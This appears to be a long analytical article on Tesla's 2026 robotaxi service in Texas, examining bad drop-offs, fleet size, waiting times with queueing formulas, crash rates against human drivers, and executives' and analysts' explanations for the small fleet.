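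The missed left turn has a different explanation, since the car reached the intersection and was apparently free to use the road beyond it. Left turns are hard for any self-driving car. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a classification of 21 driving behaviors, assigns the highest safety load to a left turn without a green arrow. The car must find a gap in oncoming traffic, avoid people in the crosswalk and stay stable through the curve. Reuters does not say whether the Dallas turn had a green arrow.

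The car drove straight on at the intersection, as if the turn were forbidden. An overly cautious car would probably have waited there for a larger gap. It may have applied the "do not enter" signs on the off-ramp to the street it was supposed to take, and Reuters also thought the unusual layout had confused it. The car probably looped because navigation software calculates a new route from the car's current position after a missed turn. Unless the software also records that the turn failed, the best route may lead straight back to it. InsideEVs described an earlier case in which a robotaxi circled a parking lot because the road markings didn't allow it to use a temporary exit. The safety monitor did nothing, and the passenger called support after the car began its sixth loop.

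### Later rides

Bad drop-offs continued after May, but many had causes other than a closed downtown. In June, Bloomberg's reporter in Austin found that cars stopped across the street or several buildings away, even though there was parking out front. A ride to a coffee shop ended in an alley, where the car temporarily blocked a truck. When the reporter hailed the same car from the coffee shop a little later, it parked out of view on a different street. These errors are closer to Elluswamy's "slightly incorrect locations" than to a drop-off 15 minutes' walk from the destination.

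The same article mentions a rider whose robotaxi stopped a quarter of a mile short of his destination in April, even though a safety monitor was on board. He then saw a Waymo let a passenger out where he had wanted to stop. If he was right about the spot, parking rules can't have been the reason.

Two riders had worse experiences in August. One was Reggie Overton, who calls himself a Tesla ambassador. He booked a 2.3-mile trip with an estimated travel time of 66 minutes, slower than walking. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride and left a rider*, support told him that this was a bug. The estimate fell to 16 minutes and rose again to 57, but the route stayed the same, which suggests that the routing was faulty as well as the displayed time. An agent said he could not reroute the car. Overton's group got out and called an Uber. Steakley had written to Senator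 Markey in March that remote operators could change a car's path, so the agent may have had fewer powers than the staff she described.

The other rider, Ramos, was still posting from Dallas. On August 17 a robotaxi left him three miles from his own car, which he attributed to the late hour. At 9:30 that night, the app had displayed a message that his destination exceeded the vehicle's "remaining service time", so the limit was the car's working hours, not caution or maps. Two days later, one car missed his drop-off point and, by his account, support staff drove it to the destination remotely. Another kept passing the destination until he and his companions gave up and walked.

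In September, a passenger in Austin took a Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, from a supermarket to the Domain, a shopping district. Both are in the north of the city, about 10 minutes apart by highway. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that the ride took 70 minutes and cost $20. When the passenger booked, the app showed a price but no travel time. He could have ended the ride early.

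Other riders suggested a likely reason, and the passenger agreed. Tesla's robotaxis did not use Austin's highways, and riders said they also avoided street-level railroad crossings. The car therefore drove south alongside a commuter rail line until it reached a bridge in East Austin where it could cross. Either restriction alone might have added a few minutes to the trip, but together they ruled out all the short routes.

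In April, Musk described cars hesitating at railroad crossings. On this detour, the Cybercab seems to have stayed away from crossings altogether, so Tesla may have dealt with the hesitation by programming its routing software to avoid them. That would keep passengers from getting stuck at the tracks but make some rides much longer.

Most of these later cases come from people who posted complaints, so they are not a random sample of riders. Passengers have little to write about after an uneventful trip, while Overton's post had more than 630,000 views. Ramos, who says he enjoys finding bugs in Teslas, provided cases from both April and August.

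The number of complaints is a poor guide to the typical ride. Electrek's Fred Lambert wrote in August that he had seen a dozen similar problems in a week. He put Tesla's unsupervised driving from January to July at roughly 15,000 miles a week. At 4.5 miles per ride, the average on the first day in Austin, that would be about 3,300 rides a week, so the dozen would amount to fewer than one ride in 200. The true share is probably higher, because most passengers who have to walk a few blocks don't post about it.

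Bloomberg's ten rides are a better guide to how often this happens, because the reporter took them to test the service and did not start with a complaint. At least two of the ten had a stop in the wrong place, the alley drop-off and the pickup on the wrong street. With so few rides, the true share could be from about 3% to 56%, but even 3% is several times the share suggested by the online complaints.

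## Why does a small fleet produce long waits?

Closed areas and faulty routing explain many of the bad drop-offs. But Tesla had so few cars that riders would have faced long waits even if the cars had driven perfectly.

### Counting the cars

Tesla did not announce the size of its fleet, so the figures for spring 2026 come from other sources. Reuters cited a number that Austin officials gave in a slideshow. Robotaxi Tracker published its own counts. The Texas motor vehicle department keeps a register of automated vehicles, and new state rules made Tesla's entries public in May. Estrada reported the register's May totals in *Tesla Trails Waymo and Uber in Texas Robotaxi Registrations*, and Insurance Journal reported the June totals.

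| Date (2026) | Area | Tesla | Waymo | Basis for the Tesla figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 21 | Houston | 2 | not given | Robotaxi Tracker, in Axios |
| End of April | Dallas and Houston | 3 each | not given | Robotaxi Tracker, in Electrek |
| May | Austin | about 50 | more than 250 | City officials |
| May | All of Texas | 42 | 577 | State register |
| June 9 | All of Texas | 59 | more than 600 | State register |

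Dallas and Houston had each started with a single car, according to Electrek.

The May figures conflict because they show more Teslas in Austin than in all of Texas. The city may have included test cars, or Tesla may not have finished registering its fleet. The discrepancy is small compared with Waymo's lead over Tesla, which was about five to one in Austin and ten to one across Texas. Uber's partners Avride and Nuro had 317 and 47 cars on the May register.

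It is uncertain whether Tesla's fleet was growing. At the end of April, Electrek reported that riders had found 25 unsupervised cars in the three cities and had seen about 17 of them in the previous week. A month later, Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* put the number at 20 and called this a decline. But the 25 included every car riders had ever seen, while the 20 included only those seen in one week. The weekly count had risen from about 17 to 20, though because volunteers do the counting, this may only mean that they reported more sightings. As further evidence of a decline, Electrek pointed to the tracker's chart, on which the unsupervised fleet peaked around the start of April.

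### Registered cars and idle cars

A rider needs an idle car close enough to come. Many registered cars can't help him because they are charging, in for cleaning or out on tests. Others are on the road but busy, either with a passenger or on the way to one. Three economists, Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, put this in an equation:

L = I + tQ + TQ

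L is the number of cars in service, and I is the number that are idle. Q is the number of rides per hour, t is the average length of a ride in hours, and T is the average drive to the pickup, also in hours. If 50 cars provide 82 rides an hour, and each 15-minute ride follows a 7-minute drive to the passenger, then at any moment about 20 cars have a passenger, 10 are on their way to one and 20 are idle.

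Robotaxis in service drive many miles without a rider. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from state data that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California from July to September had no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. These miles include driving to pickups, but most of the increase came from cars with no ride assigned. Hubbard suggests that Waymo's fleet had grown faster than demand or that some cars were preparing for new territory.

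In Austin, fewer than 50 Teslas could come to any one rider. The driverless cars covered only part of the service area until early June, when Elluswamy announced that they could pick up riders anywhere in it. Before then, riders elsewhere in the area had to wait for a car with a monitor.

### The distance to the nearest idle car

If n idle cars stand at random places in a zone of area A, the chance that none is within a distance r of the rider is about e^(−πr²n/A). Adding up this probability over all distances gives the average distance to the nearest car:

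d ≈ 0.5 × √(A/n)

The formula ignores the edges of the zone, which matters most when there are few cars. The error is small even for one car in a square zone, where the exact factor is 0.52.

The table below is illustrative and uses none of Tesla's data. It assumes Austin's 244 square miles, drives 1.3 times as long as the straight-line distance, and an average speed of 20 mph.

| Idle cars | Average drive to the rider | Minutes |
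|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 miles | 30 |
| 2 | 7.2 miles | 22 |
| 4 | 5.1 miles | 15 |
| 10 | 3.2 miles | 10 |
| 40 | 1.6 miles | 5 |

The drive to a rider shortens with the square root of the number of idle cars, so Tesla would need four times as many idle cars to halve it. The benefit may be smaller in practice. Castillo and colleagues estimated from Uber's records in Manhattan that doubling the number of idle cars shortens the drive by 16% to 29%, compared with 29% under the square-root formula. They note that the formula, which is for a two-dimensional area, doesn't fit Manhattan perfectly because the island is long and narrow.

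The formula can also be used to estimate the number of idle cars from the wait. About half of the waits in the Austin log were longer than 15 minutes, which corresponds to four idle cars. If the app was offering idle cars, Tesla typically had about four available in the whole zone. It may have had fewer, since some quotes were probably for cars still carrying other passengers. Robotaxi Tracker uses similar reasoning to estimate how many cars are available. It assumes that all the cars are busy if even the shortest quote among its sampling points is 10 minutes or more.

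Distance matters less in Dallas and Houston. A single idle car in a 25-square-mile zone is about 10 minutes away at 20 mph. The Dallas reporter's app showed a 19-minute wait, but he was traveling at rush hour, and his car later averaged about 9 mph. At that speed, a single idle car would take about 22 minutes to reach a rider. The 19-minute estimate is therefore consistent with either one idle car somewhere in the zone or a nearer car that first had to finish a ride.

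### The chance that every car is busy

The distance formula assumes that at least one car is idle, so it can't explain the 36 minutes when no car was available to the Dallas reporter.

Telephone companies had the same problem a century ago. With few lines and calls at random times, some callers found every line busy. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how often this would happen. For m cars, his loss formula gives the share of requests refused as

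B = (Eᵐ/m!) / (1 + E + E²/2! + … + Eᵐ/m!)

E, the load, is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request occupies a car. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that a refused rider gives up.

If a fleet has only one car, and a request arrives once an hour on average and keeps the car busy for 30 minutes, demand is half of the car's capacity. After each ride the car is idle for an hour on average, then busy for half an hour, so it is busy a third of the time and the app refuses a third of the requests.

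In the next table, also an illustration, demand is half of each fleet's capacity. The last column shows the same number of requests with one car off the road, as it would be for charging or repair.

| Cars in the fleet | Refused, all cars working | Refused, one car off the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 31% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.7% |

Every fleet in the table has the same amount of work per car, but the bigger fleets refuse far fewer riders. Two cars are less likely to both be busy than one car is to be busy, and ten are hardly ever all busy at once. A large fleet can also lose a car without much effect, while losing one in Dallas would reduce service by a third.

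Dallas and Houston had one to three cars each, which put them in the worst part of the table. The load would be heavier at rush hour. If it equaled the fleet's full capacity, the app would refuse 35% of requests with three cars and 50% with one. Riders would then often see "No rides available nearby" even if the cars were working properly.

The length of the gaps is harder to explain. If three cars were working and each request took 25 minutes of a car's time, one would become free about every eight minutes. A gap of half an hour or more suggests that fewer than three were working or that other people got the free cars first. Tesla's app doesn't queue refused riders, so each free car goes to whoever requests one at the right moment. In Houston, where the reporter saw the same car twice, there may have been only one on the road.

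The formula predicts that Austin's 50 cars would almost never all be busy at once if each were busy half the time, yet the Reuters reporter found no car on 27% of his checks. A working fleet of 50 would turn away that many riders only if demand were about 30% more than it could serve with every car busy all the time. Tesla may have had that much demand. Otherwise, far fewer than 50 cars were working, or Tesla sometimes stopped the whole service, as it did in the rain. Fleet size alone therefore explains the gaps in availability in Dallas and Houston better than those in Austin.

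### Long pickups keep cars busy

The two calculations treat distance and refusals separately, but each problem makes the other worse. When few cars are idle, the nearest one tends to be far away, so it takes longer to reach the passenger, which leaves fewer idle cars for the next rider. Castillo and colleagues call these long drives "wild goose chases".

Their equation can be rearranged to give the number of rides per hour:

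Q = (L − I)/(t + T)

A third illustration uses 50 working cars and 15-minute rides. Its pickup times come from the distance formula, with the same assumptions about Austin as before.

| Idle cars | Average drive to the pickup | Rides per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 minutes | 82 |
| 8 | 11 minutes | 98 |
| 2 | 22 minutes | 79 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 65 |

As the number of idle cars falls from 20 to 8, the fleet carries more people, and each waits a little longer. Below 8, waits grow further and the fleet carries fewer people. With two idle cars, nearly all the cars are busy, but they spend 22 minutes reaching each passenger for a 15-minute ride. With 20 idle cars, the fleet could provide about the same number of rides, and passengers would wait a third as long.

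A smaller fleet reaches this point sooner. With 25 cars over the same area, the service could provide at most 42 rides an hour, fewer than half of the 98 possible with 50 cars, and the average pickup would take 14 minutes. With 250 cars, it could provide about 640 rides an hour, over six times as many as with 50 cars, and the average pickup would take five and a half minutes, half as long as with 50.

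Castillo and colleagues looked for the effect in Uber's Manhattan trips from December 2016 to February 2017. They found that, for a given number of drivers, the number of trips fell once pickup times became long enough. Cancellations and unserved requests rose steeply when there were too few idle cars relative to those on their way to passengers. In their account, Uber's drivers also earn less on long pickups, so some go home and the shortage gets worse. This part doesn't apply to Tesla, because low earnings don't take robotaxis off the road.

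A company can prevent these chases by raising prices at busy times, refusing some requests or limiting how far a car may drive to a pickup. The published version of *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025) found that raising prices works better than changing how the company assigns cars. Refusing requests keeps the cars efficient but makes the service unreliable for riders.

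Tesla seems to have made little use of prices to manage demand, at least in California. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that Obi, in its Bay Area study, found no sign that Tesla charged more when demand was high. Tesla's average fare there was $8.17, against $15.47 for Lyft, the next cheapest. If Tesla priced rides the same way in Texas, cheap fares would have attracted riders at the busiest hours, and only refusals and long waits would have limited demand.

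The phrase "no rides available nearby" may mean that Tesla also limits the distance to a pickup. Any limit must have been loose in Austin, where riders sometimes waited more than half an hour. Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025), in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms*, found that a poorly chosen limit can leave the service stuck with long pickups. They recommend one limit for when a new request comes in and another for when a car becomes free, both adjusted to the supply of cars.

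### Clustered requests, charging and bookings ahead

The calculations assume that cars and riders are scattered at random, but real requests come in clusters. *The Robotaxi Placement Problem* (2026) describes how, when several people in one neighborhood want a ride, the nearest car can take only the first and the others have to wait for cars from farther away. A robotaxi company can prepare for this better than Uber can, since it decides where every idle car waits. Good placement could make waits shorter than the distance formula predicts if the fleet is large, but it can do little when only one car is idle.

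Charging reduces the number of cars available for rides. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of managing electric robotaxi fleets, assumes that even an idle car uses a third as much power as a moving one. It also places the charging depot away from the center of demand, because a large site in or near central Manhattan would be hard to find, so its cars also lose time driving to and from the charger. Musk said in April that the robotaxis were using Tesla's existing charging stations and service centers. The company was still seeking permits for a hub in the Dallas area, where the cars would get daily cleaning and checks.

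Erlang's formula assumes that the service refuses every request that arrives while all the cars are busy. Tesla's app can instead assign a car that is still finishing another ride, so some riders get a long wait rather than a refusal. But riders who are refused often try again, as the Dallas reporter did, and each new attempt competes with other people's requests.

### Simulated fleets and Waymo's waits

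In *Operations of a Shared Autonomous Vehicle Fleet for the Austin, Texas Market*, Fagnant, Kockelman and Bansal (2015) simulated a robotaxi service in a 288-square-mile zone of Austin, somewhat larger than Tesla's, with about 56,000 trips a day. On a trial day, the program added a car whenever someone had waited ten minutes and no free car was yet within a ten-minute drive. This produced a fleet of 1,977 cars, which they then ran for another simulated day.

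The average simulated wait was one minute, rising to just under four between 5 and 6 p.m. Both figures are somewhat low because the program assigns cars every five minutes and has everyone request a ride at exactly those times. The researchers estimate that requests between those times would add about two and a half minutes. The waits are also short partly because the program kept adding cars until nobody waited too long. Meeting that standard took nearly seven cars per square mile, while Tesla's 50 cars in Austin amounted to one for every five square miles.

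In an earlier simulation by Fagnant and Kockelman, idle cars were moved toward expected demand between blocks two miles wide. This reduced the number of five-minute waits by 82%, with a slightly smaller fleet.

A small fleet can keep waits short if it has a narrow task. In *Use of Shared Automated Vehicles for First-Mile Last-Mile Service*, Huang, Kockelman and colleagues (2021) simulated 30 cars taking Austin passengers to and from rail stations in the morning rush. Each car served about ten people in three hours, and the average wait was 3.4 minutes. Tesla's three cars in Dallas had to cover trips between any two points in a zone of at least 24 square miles.

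Waymo, whose cars in Austin come through the Uber app, is the best comparison for actual waits there. Its average wait is three to six minutes at normal times and 10 to 15 at peak hours, according to the Austin American-Statesman, as cited in Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026). The American-Statesman's reporters also ordered two Teslas and waited 29 and 13 minutes. Star-Telegram doesn't explain how the Waymo averages were calculated, so they are less reliable than a log of checks.

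Obi's study of the San Francisco area has a much larger sample and includes fleet sizes. Tesla had about 156 cars there and Waymo had roughly 1,000, or 6.4 times as many. If the same share of each fleet were idle and both covered the same area, Waymo's waits would be about 2.5 times shorter under the square-root formula. By the same formula, a fleet of Waymo's size would cut Tesla's average wait from nearly 16 minutes to a little over six, close to the three to six that Obi measured for Tesla's rivals. The difference in fleet size could therefore account for most of Tesla's longer wait in California.

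## Why did Tesla run so few cars?

More cars would have shortened the waits, and Tesla had no shortage of them. Its Berlin factory alone built more than 61,000 in the first quarter of 2026, a rate that would produce as many cars as the whole Austin robotaxi fleet in about two hours. Tesla's executives offered several explanations for the fleet's small size over the spring and summer.

### What Tesla told investors in April

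Musk said on April 22 that the limiting factor was "really rigorous validation" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He said he did not want a single accident or injury as the service expanded, and that there had been none so far.

A shareholder had asked why, if validation was the bottleneck, Tesla didn't put thousands of cars on the road to finish it sooner. Elluswamy answered that Tesla also gets evidence from customers, who had driven nearly 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, and from its own test cars across the country. When a person has to step in, Tesla simulates what would have happened if they hadn't and uses the results to help decide whether to expand.

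This method lets Tesla study rare dangers without exposing passengers to them, but it depends on how well the simulator predicts crashes that never took place. A Wells Fargo analyst asked for figures such as miles per intervention and miles per accident. Elluswamy said Tesla tracked all of them, but he did not provide any.

Musk's other reason was the software. He considered the current version, 14.3, good enough to drive without supervision and already safer than a human. He expected version 15 by early 2027 at the latest and thought it would be safer still. He thought it wrong to deploy robotaxis at very large scale while Tesla knew of improvements it had not yet made. That could justify not having 50,000 cars, but it is a poor reason for having only 50, and Musk said it depended on what one meant by large scale.

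Later in the same call, he said that "convenience issues" were the bigger limit. That is hard to reconcile with what he had said about validation, unless he meant that the cars avoided crashes by stopping too often. Either way, a larger fleet would have made the problem more visible, because it could have blocked many more streets.

### The answers in July

On the next earnings call, on July 22, Wells Fargo's Colin Langan asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds", according to CTV News. He also asked why Tesla kept expanding to new cities before it had a full fleet in one.

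Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said Tesla wanted to sort out problems in a small fleet first, and that some of these were in operations, not software. This is plausible. If one car in 50 needs rescuing every day, a fleet of 1,000 needs 20 rescues a day and enough remote agents and field workers to do them.

Elluswamy preferred to count miles. In AllMind's transcript, he says that robotaxis drive almost continuously, so even a few can cover a lot of ground, and that the miles were growing exponentially. Musk put the growth at more than 10% a week, and it was in fact about 17%. The cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by the day of the call, and Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported one million six weeks later. But the mileage did not answer Langan's question, because a car that drives all day may still be ten miles from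 the rider who needs it.

Elluswamy's reason for opening more cities was that Tesla wanted to prove its system was general, both to itself and "to other folks".

Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, pointed to regulation, saying that rules differ by city and state and Tesla had to satisfy each place in turn. This may explain why Tesla had not yet opened in some cities, but not why it ran so few cars in Austin, where it had been operating for a year. Tesla faced few rules in Texas, as Insurance Journal noted, and Waymo ran a far larger fleet there under the same rules.

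Tesla was also slow to launch where it had permission to test. It obtained test permits in Arizona and Nevada in 2025 but had not launched in either state by June 2026. A test permit does not necessarily allow a company to carry paying passengers, so Tesla may have had more paperwork to do. California officials told Bloomberg that Tesla still had not taken the steps needed to offer driverless rides there. Since Tesla had not asked for that permission, regulation is unlikely to have been the main limit on its service.

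Musk gave a different, more convincing reason on the same call. He said that if a robotaxi injured even one person, it would make headlines around the world and regulators would clamp down at once. The pace of growth therefore depended on the "march of nines", the slow work of raising reliability from, say, 99.99% to 99.999%. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. Musk named 99.999999% as the ideal but did not say whether he was counting miles, rides or something else.

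### The crash record in the spring

Tesla reported 15 crashes in Austin to NHTSA between August 2025 and the Reuters test rides. Most caused no injuries, and one sent someone to the hospital. Operators of self-driving cars must report even minor crashes, so the count looks worse than a human driver's record would.

Many of the 15 crashes happened at low speed. According to Electrek, the nine from July to November 2025 included two collisions with fixed objects, one of them at 8 mph with a minor injury, and a rear collision at 6 mph while a car was backing up. Others were potentially more serious, including a collision with a cyclist and one with an SUV in a construction zone. The next five involved a bus, a heavy truck, a pole and two other fixed objects. In the 15th, a Model Y hit a fixed object at 9 mph in January.

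Lieutenant William White of the Austin police, who oversees autonomous vehicle safety for the city, told Reuters that Tesla had had no major crashes or traffic citations and generally answered the city's questions. But he complained that the cars consistently drove 5 mph over the limit on test rides in 2025. Tesla told him it was safer to keep up with traffic, and White replied that the police would never advise programming a car to speed.

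The clean record on citations may not have lasted. In June, the investor Cathie Wood posted a video about a robotaxi ride that she called remarkable, apart from a $75 ticket that Tesla received.

Outsiders could not check much of this in the spring, because Tesla had asked regulators to redact details of its crashes. The public files gave the speed and the kind of object involved, but not the description that would show who was at fault. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) said that Waymo, Zoox and others publish such descriptions. It also reported that Tesla had amended a July 2025 crash report five months later to add that someone had gone to the hospital.

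In June, Bloomberg counted 17 incidents since the launch. In two of them, remote employees crashed the car at low speed. The fleet relies on remote staff when its software gets stuck, and each intervention carries a small risk of a crash.

### One crash per 57,000 miles

Electrek argued in May that Tesla kept its fleet small because of the crashes. By its figures, Tesla had one crash every 57,000 miles, about four times the rate of the average driver. Doubling the fleet would double the crashes, and a fleet of thousands would have enough of them to make regulators intervene. In this view, Tesla accepted long waits to keep the number of crashes down.

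The figure of one crash per 57,000 miles comes from dividing the estimated 800,000 miles the cars had driven by mid-January by the 14 crashes Tesla had reported by February (Fortune, 2026). The mileage is uncertain. Fortune put the total through November at 700,000 miles, while Electrek read about 500,000 from a Tesla chart for the same month. If the lower figure is right and the cars drove another 100,000 miles by mid-January, the rate would be one crash per 43,000 miles.

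The figure was also out of date by May. Tesla had reported only one more crash while its cars kept driving, so the rate had probably improved. Electrek itself had warned in March that a month's crash count is "meaningless" without the miles driven.

The comparison with humans is even less reliable, because it depends on which human crashes one counts. Electrek wrote in January that Tesla's crash rate was nine times the human rate. By May its multiple was about half that because Electrek had switched from police-reported crashes to an average that Tesla publishes, not because the cars had become twice as safe.

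| Human crashes counted | Miles per crash | Tesla's rate compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | 500,000 | 9 times |
| Average driver, by Tesla's figures | 229,000 | 4 times |
| Reported to the police, with a correction for unreported crashes | about 200,000 | 3.5 times |

The correction in the last row uses an NHTSA estimate that drivers don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property, which means 250 such crashes happen for every 100 in police records. Tesla cites this estimate on its methods page. The comparison may still be unfair, because Tesla has to report minor bumps, while a driver who taps a pole at 6 mph may never tell anyone. Any official estimate will therefore probably miss some of these crashes.

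The small number of crashes does not by itself explain the gap between Tesla's cars and human drivers. With 14 crashes, the 95% range for Tesla's true rate runs from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Humans average one per 229,000 miles, so even at the lowest rate in that range, Tesla's cars would have crashed at least twice as often. The main weakness of the comparison is that the Tesla and human figures count different things.

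Tesla employees were riding in the cars in all these crashes, and they had presumably prevented others. The software on its own might have done worse, which would be a good reason not to remove the monitors from many cars at once.

A sounder comparison would start with crashes that are hard to miss. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by outcome, such as an injury or an inflated airbag, and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Tesla had published nothing similar in the spring. David Zipper of MIT wrote in February that no one yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, according to Fortune (2026).

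Electrek's argument does not depend on the ratio, however. If each car drove 100 miles a day, a thousand cars would have about 640 crashes a year at Tesla's rate and about 160 at the average driver's. Either number would draw frequent press coverage. Musk made a similar point in July when he predicted the coverage that a single injury would bring. He and Electrek disagree about how safe the cars are, but both think Tesla kept the fleet small because a bad crash would be too damaging.

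### What later reports added

On the April call, Elluswamy had said that Tesla had "zero incidents" and that the federal filings showed it. This was wrong for the service as a whole, which had 15 crashes on file, though he may have meant only the cars without monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article very critical of Tesla, found no driverless crashes in the federal data before May.

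In July he made a narrower claim. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026) quotes him as saying that in any reported incident, someone else had hit a stationary Tesla. By then the crash descriptions were readable, and the two in the latest filing matched his claim. EVwire reported that human drivers hit one robotaxi while it waited at a red light in Austin and another while it was parked in Dallas. Neither robotaxi had a passenger.

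At that stage, a clean record proved little. The website Live in the Future calculated that human drivers, at a rate of 2.78 incidents per million miles, would have about a one in three chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. Tesla would need about 1.08 million miles without an incident to show that its cars had a lower rate.

It passed that distance in September, but by then its safety record had worsened. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes by the end of that month: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One crash sent someone to the hospital. Including the 19 crashes in cars with monitors, the total since July 2025 was 43.

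A remote employee was driving in five of the 43 crashes. In June, Bloomberg had counted two. In four of the five, according to their descriptions, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took over. Motorhead found no such case among more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This supports Taneja's point that some of the problems were operational.

Motorhead also concluded that crashes were rising faster than miles, but this seems to be wrong for the driverless cars. Assuming steady growth between Tesla's two announcements, they had driven roughly 470,000 miles by the end of July. By the end of September they had driven nearly 2 million. That comes to one crash per 52,000 miles up to the end of July and one per 100,000 miles in August and September. There were too few crashes to be sure that the rate improved, but there is no sign that it got worse.

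On October 22 Tesla published its first safety report on the robotaxis. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item written by an AI model, gives the main figures. The cars had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) by October 18. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over the same distance.

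This is the right kind of comparison, and the distance is long enough for the result to be meaningful. If the robotaxis were only as safe as Tesla's estimate for humans, the chance of no injury crashes would be about one in 8,000. But the report's count of zero conflicts with the federal data, which include a driverless crash that put someone in the hospital by September. Tesla may have defined injury more narrowly, or left out crashes in which a remote employee was driving. The conflict affects trust in the report more than the safety comparison, since one injury crash where humans would have nine is still a very good result.

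The benchmark may favor Tesla in other ways. The cars avoided some difficult roads, and an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to get hurt. The Cybercab's early record was also mixed, with eight crashes in its first two months in Austin, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and two others caused injuries during faster tests with a driver on board.

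None of these figures existed when the Reuters reporters took their test rides. They suggest that the driverless cars were less dangerous than Electrek feared, but Tesla could not have known that from the few miles the cars had driven by April.

### Prudence, doubt or display

Analysts and academics who looked at the small fleet in the spring mostly agreed that Tesla was being careful, but they drew different conclusions from its caution.

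Seth Goldstein of the investment research firm Morningstar attributed the small number of cars to caution. In Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout*, he said the stakes were very high and that Tesla did not want to risk an incident when it was not completely confident.

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had read Musk's examples of stuck cars as signs of immature technology, was harsher. He told Bloomberg that Tesla was "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies" and that the Texas service seemed to be mostly publicity or a showcase for investors. He also noted that Tesla offers its California rides, which have human drivers, through the same robotaxi app. Tesla's lawyer had told the state that the software in those cars was not designed to work without a human watching it.

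Goldstein and Smith disagree less than they seem to about Tesla's confidence, since both thought the company had doubts about its cars. Their main dispute is over whether the service was a showcase. Elluswamy wanted to prove something to "other folks" by opening more cities, which gives some support to Smith's view that it was. A company that cared only about riders would probably have put its few extra cars in Austin, where people were already waiting. But Tesla had registered more than 1,500 cars in Texas by late 2026, and a showcase does not need that many.

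Garrett Nelson, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, called the financial liability and regulatory consequences of a mistake "enormous". Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the industry's cautionary example. In 2023 one of its cars struck and injured a pedestrian in California. State and federal investigations followed, Cruise's operating permit was suspended, and General Motors eventually closed the business.

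Cruise shows why Musk's standard of no injuries at all leads to a small fleet. Tesla's October report gives a human benchmark of about 2.9 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would have about five injury crashes a year, and a thousand cars would have two a week. The larger fleet would need to be about 150 times as safe as human drivers to have even odds of going a year without one. Tesla could meet Musk's standard for a while with a few dozen cars and some luck, but it could not run a large service without accepting some injuries.

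## Did the findings contradict the momentum investors saw?

Tesla's caution disappointed investors who had expected the fleet to grow quickly, but some still welcomed the launches in Dallas and Houston. Reuters opened its May 12 article by reporting that "some investors touted momentum" for Musk's plan to turn Tesla into a driverless-technology company, without naming them, and then described the poor service its reporters had found. Several analysts and fund managers who had commented publicly since April 18 disagreed about how important the launches were.

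### Who welcomed the launches

The closest match to Reuters' description is a note by Morgan Stanley analyst Andrew Percoco. On April 19, the day after the announcement, he called the launches "tangible progress" amid growing skepticism about Tesla's timeline, according to Benzinga's *Tesla Robotaxi Launches In Dallas, Houston Represent ‘Tangible Progress’*. He saw a "material evolution" from Austin, where Tesla had kept employees in the cars for months. He thought a successful rollout would speed up development of driverless software for customers' own cars, which would help Tesla sell cars and pay for its other projects. But he kept his neutral rating and $415 price target.

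Alexander Perry of Bank of America was more positive. Parameter (2026) reported that he described the expansion as a catalyst for the shares and repeated his advice to buy them. He wrote that Tesla was entering the "early stages of monetizing its autonomy efforts" in a ride-hailing market he valued at more than $1 trillion.

Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, one of Tesla's most enthusiastic followers on Wall Street, mentioned the two cities in his preview of the company's results, according to Yahoo Finance's *Tesla's robotaxi roll-out and AI roadmap to steal the show* (2026). Even he thought investors were "at a crossroads" over how quickly Tesla's AI business would develop, as quoted by Sri (2026) in *Tesla Stock Under Pressure Ahead Of Q1 Print*. After the results, he wrote that "the path is here" and that Tesla was becoming a "physical AI stalwart", referring to AI that operates machines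 such as cars and robots. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management said Tesla's plan to spend more than $25 billion in 2026 would widen its lead in "physical AI", according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Stock Heads For Another Red Day* (2026).

Percoco, Perry and Ives advise investors, while Munster manages money himself. Cathie Wood of ARK Invest does too, but the robotaxi ride she called remarkable took place in June, too late for Reuters to have been referring to it. In January, when Tesla first carried passengers in Austin without a monitor, her colleague Tasha Keeney said, "From here, it's all about scale," according to Asianet Newsable. Opening two more cities with a car or two in each was a very small step by that standard.

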